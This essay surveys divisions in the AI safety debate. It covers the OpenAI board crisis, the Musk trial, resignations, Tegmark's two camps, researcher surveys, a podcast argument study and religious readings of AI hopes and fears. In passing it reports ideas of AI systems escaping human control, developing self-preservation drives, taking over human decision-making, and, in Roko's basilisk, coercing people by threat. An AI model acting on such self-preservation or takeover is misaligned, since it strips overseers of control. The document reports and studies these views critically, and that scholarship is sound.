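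Journalists and commentators often described this as a battle that accelerationists won against effective altruists. Torres repeated that account in Truthdig but noted that Altman was a poor example of an accelerationist, because he had asked the government to regulate AI. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in Altman's absence, didn't fit either side. He called himself "a doomer" and also "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI.

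The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal and reported in March 2024, but OpenAI published only a summary. According to the summary, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had an obvious interest in denying that its products were unsafe.

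The directors nevertheless agree in their accounts that trust was the main issue. Toner told an interviewer that in October 2023 she had co-published a paper that made Anthropic's approach to safety look better than OpenAI's. By her account, relayed by Fortune (2024), Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed, while the board was already discussing whether to dismiss him. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), she and McCauley objected to "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight".

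Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk accused Altman and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission and presented himself as the defender of its original commitment to safety. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified in reply that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and pass that control to his children.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's head of technology, said she had been concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In one example that concerned safety, she testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. McCauley described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board could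 really oversee the business when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman said he disagreed with the former colleagues who had called him deceptive. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, so the verdict does not settle whether the board had been right.

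So the directors seem to have acted because they thought Altman was misleading them, not because they feared a particular model or wanted slower progress. The dispute was still about safety to the extent that directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot check whether a company is being careful. It was mostly among people who took the dangers of AI seriously, and it continued after Altman returned. Jan Leike, who had helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

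### What people posted about it

Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, used the crisis to study how people in and around the industry picture the future of AI. A month after Altman's dismissal, they searched LinkedIn for his name and collected about 1,900 posts. To find accounts on X, they ran six Google searches, for AI research, justice, safety, ethics, risk and harms. They listed 101 organisations from the results and took up to three people's accounts from each. These accounts yielded about 1,700 posts, roughly 280 of which mentioned Altman or OpenAI. Stanusch and Rogers then mapped which hashtags appeared together and who reposted whom, and closely read a small sample from each cluster.

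On LinkedIn they found three such pictures, or "imaginaries". In the first, which they call longtermism, posts speculated that OpenAI was close to AGI and presented the choice as one between aligning it with human values and preparing for extinction. In the second, "techno-hagiography", Altman appears as a lone genius and returning hero (one post made him a "Tech Hercules"). In the third, "regulatory ambivalence", posts called for better governance of AI but doubted that governments were competent to provide it. None of the three corresponds to the battle between accelerationists and effective altruists that commentators saw in the crisis, and the posts express hope for AGI alongside fear of it.

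Stanusch and Rogers also found opposition on X. Some users wanted urgent government regulation because they distrusted the companies, and others attacked racism and the dominance of white men in the industry. The researchers found little about the environment or labour in either sample.

Stanusch and Rogers interpret the material as showing two techniques. In "premediation", the industry talks about a future as if it had already arrived, which makes present complaints look small. In "preclusion", it admits that a problem exists but presents itself as the party best able to solve it. The posts contain both patterns, but there is little evidence that they are an industry strategy. Anyone could post about Altman on LinkedIn, and the sample included recruiters, people selling courses and cryptocurrency enthusiasts. The sampling may also explain part of the contrast between the platforms. Five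 of the six searches that produced the X accounts were for terms such as "AI justice" and "AI harms", which were bound to turn up critics, while the LinkedIn search was for Altman. Stanusch and Rogers call their result a snapshot and acknowledge a bias towards English-speaking countries and managers.

### The safety community divides

The crisis was discouraging for anyone who hoped to make AI safe from inside a company. Directors had used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive and lost their own seats within a week.

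By then MIRI was giving up on the inside route altogether. Its leaders had for decades regarded persuading the public as a distraction, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. After the *Time* article, Yudkowsky and Soares took their call for a worldwide ban to a general audience with their 2025 book. In February 2026 they hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. In March Soares spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly because it was becoming too commercial. The protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One of their demands was that chief executives commit to a pause if all the others did too.

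Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had described this division in 2025 as a growing split between two camps of people who identify with AI safety. Camp A would "race to superintelligence safely" because its members think somebody will build it anyway, given capitalism, weak regulation or China, and would rather their own company or country came first. Camp B would not race, because its members expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable or to lead to tyranny or extinction. He added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines.

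The two camps disagree mainly about whether a careful developer can solve alignment in time. If one can, it matters a great deal who builds a superintelligent machine first, and a safety-minded company does some good by staying ahead of its competitors. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to control such a machine, it makes no difference who builds it first.

As evidence for the split, Tegmark compared two statements. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2025 he offered the heads of all the leading American AI companies a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. None of them signed. The contrast suggests a split, but they may have had other reasons for not signing. Tegmark concedes that the 2025 statement does not define its terms as a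 law would, and he reports that an employee of a leading company wanted to sign but feared for his career. He is also a partisan of Camp B, and few members of Camp A would say they want to "race".

Effective altruists disagree about which camp their movement belongs to. One concluded with dismay that most of its money and influence belonged to Camp A. Another responded with an informal poll in which 60 percent wanted a pause, now or after some warning sign, or wanted nobody ever to build AGI. The poll had 39 votes, none from a large donor, so both may be right. Some proposals also fall between the camps. Axios' *First look* describes a July 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, co-written by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, that would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China. Several companies would work toward it slowly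 and publish everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network.

Opponents of the race are divided about whether to build a mass movement. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a campaign which takes up jobs, data centres and child safety will neglect extinction risk and waste the experts' credibility. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. The argument became more urgent on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on a forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet, and cites the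 climate movement, which grew without comparable attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because climate campaigners rarely tell people that a few named companies may kill everyone within years.

### Resignations and rival proposals

In September 2026 the dispute inside the companies became public again. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026) that public attention to the risk then surged. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. Hubinger took extinction seriously, as Coxon did, but chose to stay at Anthropic. By early October David Robinson,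 who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). His advice contradicts the extinction-risk camp's long-standing strategy of seeking influence inside the companies. Gaining such influence was the main reason for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and many researchers took jobs at AI companies hoping to do the same. If they all followed Bengio's advice, the companies would lose expertise and some respectability, but the people least worried about dangerous models would be making the decisions about them. Staying has drawbacks too. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, had remarked two years earlier that something would seem to have gone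 wrong if people deeply concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

The next quarrel was between the companies' leaders. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The report also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about entrusting life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Newsweek reported that Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI governing society from AI performing a task such as driving a car, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic added that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story.

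Three years earlier, commentators had cast Altman as the accelerationist and Anthropic as the cautious alternative. Now Altman was defending human control against Anthropic, whose approach to safety Toner had preferred. Leaders of competing firms have commercial reasons to embarrass one another, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do with a superintelligence. But they were now arguing in the news about whether machines should take over from people, which Extropians had once debated on a mailing list.

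On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. According to The Next Web, the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that gave each correct next word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10.

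Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, so he did not reject the idea of pacing development, but he objected to using perplexity as the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. A company could then keep its models' text prediction at the permitted level while improving them at everything else.

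## Do individuals really fall into two camps?

Judging by surveys, most AI researchers do not fall into two camps. Many expect advanced AI to do more good than harm but also see a real chance of human extinction. The two-camp picture better fits people who argue about extinction in public, though even some of them have drawn both hopeful and gloomy conclusions.

If people fell into two camps, the data would show two clusters, one with high hopes and little fear and the other the reverse. If they fell on a continuum, they would spread out along a single line from carefree to alarmed. If their opinions varied on several dimensions, someone's estimate of extinction risk would be a poor guide to how much good they expect from AI or how fast they want it.

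### What the large surveys find

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. People were then divided mainly over whether to take superintelligence seriously. Some worried about it, while others ignored it or considered it science fiction.

The survey that best measures hope and fear separately dates from October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues how likely they thought various outcomes were, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. So about a third of respondents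 expected AI to turn out well but also took extinction seriously. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. According to Gizmodo, the researchers also disagreed about whether AI progress should speed up or slow down.

In a separate question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. A mean three times the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates, but these two numbers alone cannot show whether that minority forms a distinct group.

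Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey by Grace and her colleagues, and other researchers complain that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it and pressed people for probabilities they had no basis for. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that her team paid people to take part, and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that enthusiasts for the topic did not produce the result, but it also suggests that many of the estimates were guesses made on the spot. Grace advises treating them as rough.

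*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the latest large survey with full published results. In the summer of 2024, 4,260 researchers answered questions about their worries but were not asked to estimate probabilities. About 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. Asked for their greatest worry, about 3 percent named existential risk and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent.

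O'Donovan and his colleagues present the 3 percent as a corrective to the attention paid to existential risk. It shows that few researchers put extinction first. But they asked about people's greatest worry, so the figure leaves out anyone who worries about extinction but worries more about something else. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The survey therefore cannot update the 2023 finding that a third of researchers combined optimism with a real fear of extinction. Its response rate was also low. The reported 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey, and O'Donovan and his colleagues analysed answers from only about 4 percent of the 99,516 people they had invited.

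About half of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that they also saw more benefits than risks. Yet they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, by 5 percent to 1 percent. Belief that AGI is inevitable therefore goes with both more enthusiasm and more fear. These results compare groups, however, so the believers who wanted speed may not have been the ones who feared extinction.

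A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O’Donovan and colleagues summarise, gives better evidence about individuals. Bao's team used a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
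| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists in the survey saw both great benefits and great risks, and only about 30 percent were clearly positive or sceptical. But the survey covered AI's effects on society in general, so an ambivalent scientist may have been thinking of lost jobs or false news rather than extinction.

Results also depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports survey answers from the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Before the event, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50 percent, ten times the median among researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys, which may explain part of the difference, but people who choose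 to attend an event on existential risk are also an unusual group.

Researchers may have become more cautious since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is an opinion about policy, which people can hold for many reasons besides fear of extinction.

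### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for beliefs that tend to go together. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to a catastrophe caused by AI.) Field e-mailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 answers. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

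Field found two clusters. People who regard AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and they want AGI sooner. People who regard AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of how much risk would be worth taking for faster growth, cites Field as identifying two polarised camps.

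Field's data do not show that individuals fall into two camps. Field correlated statements with one another and did not sort people into groups, and the same correlations would appear if respondents were spread evenly along a line from relaxed to worried. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, offers a rough test. It would be 2 if half the respondents strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed, and about 1.4 if they were spread evenly over all five answers. Field's figures lie between 1.03 and 1.32, so the experts were not clustered at opposite extremes, although a milder split between "agree" and "disagree" could produce figures this low.

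Many respondents also held beliefs from both clusters. Seventy-seven percent agreed with the "agent" view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed with the "tool" view that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. The two answers are consistent if a respondent thinks the danger is real but exaggerated.

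Field's other main finding is that the experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned. One such concept is "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. Only 21 percent of the experts knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another is "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this concept, 15 percent thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

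Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so worry could lead to familiarity instead. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, though a few minutes' reading is a modest test and only 87 people got past this stage.

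These findings are tentative because the sample is small. The results for safety researchers come from about ten people, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study. Field acknowledges that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

### Where public arguments diverge

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies arguments instead of questionnaire answers. It uses language models to analyse interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives. The paper was first released in December 2025, and the current version covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

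Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks on AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. They also filled in premises that the speaker seemed to take for granted. They then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they identified the conflicting premises and marked a conflict as a "root" if settling the other conflicts would not remove it.

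On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and only 16 were neutral. About 82 percent of the optimistic-pessimistic pairs were incompatible, compared with 37 percent for jobs and 26 percent for human relationships. The next table compares the root conflicts about existential risk with those expected if every type of premise were equally contentious. Definitions make up the remainder.

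| Type of premise | Share of root conflicts | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually and thinks well-behaved AIs will help contain dangerous ones, as spam filters contain spam. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a fatal mistake. Their values hardly differ, so evidence about how the technology develops could in principle bring their views closer.

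This is the best evidence for two camps, but its units are conclusions rather than people. Koçak and her colleagues had to exclude 40 pairs in which the same person had reached both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion. Those pairs could come from 40 people or from a few who talked a lot. A podcast host also has reason to invite guests with strong opinions, which would leave people with moderate views underrepresented.

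The optimistic side is also less unified than the label suggests. One of its most common arguments, made by ten speakers, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Someone who believes this has no reason to expect AI to cause extinction or end death and disease soon. The classification groups these sceptics with people who want superintelligence as fast as possible.

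Koçak and her colleagues may also underestimate disagreement about values. The models inferred 42.5 percent of the value judgements because the speakers never stated them. If a guest does not say whether human survival matters, a model may supply the conventional answer. Koçak and her colleagues reply that a separate project, in which opposing experts talked for months, also found that forecasts and causal beliefs mattered more than morals. This supports their finding for experts willing to join such a project, but some people in AI companies hold values that few would state in a public interview.

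### People who hope and fear at once

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at leading AI companies off the record, for about an hour each. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she asks them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all of them, whatever their politics or views on AI, had no idea and expected few jobs to be left. Some also think the technology might kill everyone. They continue to build it, some because they expect it to benefit humanity, and others because they think it will come anyway or want to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" forms.

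Sun also met influential people who did not much care whether humans stay in control. One told her he was more worried that "the monkeys are still running the show", by which he meant humans. She does not think this is the majority view. Her interviews reveal opinions that a questionnaire about risks and benefits would miss, but nobody can check them because her sources are anonymous. Some are also her friends, and she does not say how many people held each opinion.

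Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written about both his hopes and his fears for AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described the dangers, including systems that escape human control and people who use AI for mass killing or to seize power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race to superintelligence, quotes his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

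The essays are consistent with each other, because Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe leaves at least 75 percent for other outcomes. His estimate includes disasters that people would survive, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates of extinction, and as the head of an AI company he has a stake in how people see the technology. Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence also combines great hopes with a real risk of extinction.

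He is hardly alone in the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" and warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who later took opposite sides in the argument about perplexity. A signature shows that someone accepts the wording, but not how likely they think a disaster is, and the colleagues who declined to sign may think differently.

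### More than one dimension

Bristow and colleagues argue that people hold many different views on AI. They were writing about AI ethics and AI safety, but much of their argument applies here too. They list questions on which people can differ independently, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether anyone can still steer the technology, and whether openly released models will be dangerous. Both the political left and right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. Bristow and colleagues support their argument with examples, not a survey of their own.

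The measurements mostly suggest that individuals do not fall into two camps. Researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction appear to form a continuum, with most giving low numbers and a minority giving very high ones. Expected benefits are a separate dimension, because many people have both high hopes and serious fears. Belief in AGI is another, and it seems to strengthen both the hopes and the fears. People's preferred speed of development does not follow from their estimate of the danger either. The two camps that Max Tegmark described both take the danger seriously but disagree about whether to race. Another dimension, from Sun's interviews, is whether people think humans should remain in charge at all. Nobody has measured all of these in the same people, and the large surveys sampled AI researchers in general, not transhumanists, rationalists or accelerationists, whose opinions may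 cluster more.

Labels can still divide people whose opinions overlap. Sun says accelerationists have made "doomer" close to a slur in Silicon Valley, meaning a pessimist who would have opposed the Industrial Revolution. She thinks that this discourages young people from working on safety and that opponents of regulation use the word effectively in Washington. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance therefore has a reason to keep quiet, which would make the two camps look further apart in public than they are in private. Koçak and her colleagues worry that disagreements now based mainly on forecasts and causal beliefs could become conflicts of identity, which evidence would do less to settle.

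## Are the hope and the fear a form of religion?

Many AI researchers have great hopes for the technology and also fear that it may kill everyone. Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings, such as the Book of Revelation, combine hope and fear in a similar way. In them, the present world is corrupt, a catastrophe will soon end it, and a perfect world will follow, so believers have reason both to long for the end and to dread it. Several scholars argue that AI optimists and the extinction-risk camp tell much the same story without God.

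The comparison to religion describes some people very well, above all Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. But it is little help in judging whether superintelligence will arrive or what it will do, and the scholars who have studied the subject longest mostly do not use it to answer those questions.

### Salvation by computer

The best-known version of this comparison comes from the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he named three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robots and AI, and went through them in detail in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010).

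In these books the alienation comes from having a body. Moravec and Kurzweil value the mind and think the body holds it back, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec thought the worst thing about death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". The singularity then rescues humanity, and its arrival is as certain as that of God's kingdom in the older texts. Kurzweil bases this certainty on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, under which orderly systems such as human culture progress exponentially. Finally, people receive new bodies by copying their minds into machines. In time they live in virtual worlds and need no physical body, and intelligence spreads outwards until the whole universe thinks. Moravec and Kurzweil even expect to resurrect the dead by simulating them so precisely that the copy counts as the person.

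Geraci classifies transhumanism as a religion without suggesting that these writers are secretly devout. Almost all of them reject the biblical God, and he praises their honesty about their spiritual aims, since Kurzweil openly calls his work a "spiritual quest". Geraci borrows his definition from the historian David Chidester, for whom religion means working out what it is to be human in relation to what is more and less than human. He also borrows Chidester's term "authentic fake" for practices that are fraudulent but still serve real religious functions, such as giving people a community and a sense of purpose. Chidester's definition of religion would also cover a good deal of moral philosophy and most arguments about animal minds, so it is unsurprising that transhumanism meets it.

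Geraci uses Japan to show that a culture can think about robots religiously without expecting an apocalypse. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in man-made things as well as in trees and rivers. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, although he has denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. These examples suggest that religion affects how people respond to robots, but they do not show that Japanese engineers are less likely to believe in a singularity. Geraci asks for much more data.

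The story also may not have come from Christianity at all. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, the sociologist Hughes (2012) finds the same wishes in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, whose hero seeks immortality, and in a Buddhist prophecy that people will live for 80,000 years, without war or want, under the coming Buddha. If so many cultures have imagined this, people who hate death and expect great power may well arrive at the story without borrowing it. Geraci still argues, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, that the salvation science promises has its roots in Christian theology. The anthropologist Beth Singler told Farsight that talk in Europe and North America of AI as a god mostly reflects a Protestant, Western European sensibility, but that other religions have produced similar interpretations.

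Geraci has stronger evidence for how widely these ideas had spread. Thirty percent of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed had read at least one of the books. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Kurzweil's Singularity University. Kurzweil also spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill. Geraci credits him and other advocates with a doubling of federal spending on the field, but does not show that the testimony changed anyone's vote. But at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed such claims before.

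Nearly all of his main sources are optimists, however. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, covers both camps. It compares the optimists to postmillennial Christians, who expect to build the golden age themselves through gradual work, and calls only the pessimists apocalyptic. Geraci had put the optimists in the apocalyptic category. Two careful classifications can differ because Kurzweil's future resembles both models, since engineers build it but could not prevent it.

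### Hope at a conference, despair on a forum

Singler studied both the hope and the fear firsthand. She calls her approach an "anthropology of anxiety", which means recording incidents of fear, the forms they take and the culture that shapes them. In a 2019 article, she compared a transhumanist conference, her example of "existential hope", with the LessWrong forum, her example of "existential despair".

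A philosophical society founded by undergraduates organised the two-day conference in a hall hired from an old British university. The society's Facebook group had 681 members, but only 50 to 60 people attended on the busier day. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, and the organisers and main speakers were all white men, most of them German, Austrian, Swiss or British. Oil paintings of the university's illustrious men hung in the hall. Singler took part in the discussions and joined a small group for people who knew nothing of the society's aims, although she had studied such ideas before. She withheld the names of the speakers, the society and the university.

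The society's founder opened by asking what the good is and what people should do with new technologies such as AI and genetic engineering. A speaker whom Singler calls E answered that people had a strong duty to abolish unpleasant experience in all sentient beings. E hoped to modify people to be happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower classes content with a drug. E replied that Huxley's society was stagnant, but that happier citizens would be more active and want to explore, because low moods go with defeat and submission. The discussion moved on to posthumans who would leave Earth, which speakers treated as disposable. E also told the audience, mainly early-career academics, to do more than write journal articles.

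The hoped-for new bodies reminded Singler of the glorified bodies of the resurrected, and the search for one ultimate ground of goodness sounded to her like talk about God. When she said so in the newcomers' group, people strongly denied it. She concludes that such groups draw on religious language, perhaps unconsciously. She also thinks anxiety underlies the hope, because people who dream of abolishing suffering are distressed by the world as it is.

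Singler mostly read LessWrong without posting, a method known as "lurking". She named none of the contributors except Yudkowsky, who was already a public figure. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84 percent of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views, but only about 30 percent came from families without any. Many respondents therefore came from families whose religious views they did not share, which makes her idea of an unconscious inheritance more plausible but does not prove it.

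Singler compared the forum LessWrong with Twitter, where people had reacted to a 2018 video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, leaping over obstacles. They posted short expressions of alarm, references to the *Terminator* films, and jokes. LessWrong members wrote long philosophical arguments, but Singler found anxiety there too, most clearly in an episode from 2010.

### Roko's basilisk

That year a member called Roko described a future superintelligence whose goal is to end suffering and promote human flourishing. The sooner people build it, the more good it can do, so it would have a motive to make people in the past work harder on it. It could not send a message back in time, but someone in 2010 might predict that it would punish everyone who had known about it and failed to help, and might start helping out of fear. Decision theorists call this influence "acausal" because it works only through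 the person's prediction of what the machine will do. If the machine could simulate people, it could punish even those who had died, by tormenting their copies for ever. Only those who had heard the argument were in danger, and the idea was named after the basilisk, a mythical creature whose gaze turns people to stone.

Yudkowsky removed the post and banned discussion of it, writing that it had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. Some members said they had heard the same thing at Sunday school. Others recognised Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. If the possible torment is infinite, even a tiny probability of it produces an infinite expected loss, so any finite sacrifice seems worth making. The basilisk has the same weakness as the wager. One can just as easily imagine a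 machine that torments the people who *did* help, and two opposing infinite threats give no guidance about whether to help.

Singler had already analysed the episode in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017) as "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns in the lives of people who do not consider themselves religious. Last Word on Nothing quotes her interest in seeing an "explicitly secular community" adopt religious categories. Her 2019 article draws on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who traced taboos about dirt to "matter out of place", and suggests that AI frightens people as "mind out of place", a mind where they do not expect one. The basilisk also confuses past and future, since it acts now but does not exist yet.

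"Mind out of place" explains the tweets about Atlas better than it explains LessWrong, whose members had expected minds in machines for years and devoted much of the forum to the subject. The basilisk is also an awkward example of despair, because Roko's machine torments people for the sake of a wonderful future.

One episode also cannot represent a forum with thousands of members. The Wikipedia entry *Roko's basilisk* says that people later dismissed reports of panicked users as exaggerated or inconsequential, and that the ban lasted five years. In later comments quoted in RationalWiki's entry of the same name, Yudkowsky put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping at "~0", argued that rational agents ignore blackmail, and called removing the post, which his ban had made famous, "a huge mistake". Singler compared a whole conference with LessWrong's most notorious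 episode, which was bound to make the forum look more fearful.

Singler is better at showing how hope and fear lead to action. E wanted the audience to do more than publish. On the forum, she saw links to effective altruism. Some effective altruists pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity for life, which she likens to tithing. Critics accused LessWrong of using the basilisk to raise money for AI research. Singler offers no evidence that it did, and LessWrong's founder banned discussion of the basilisk, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted frightened readers to donate.

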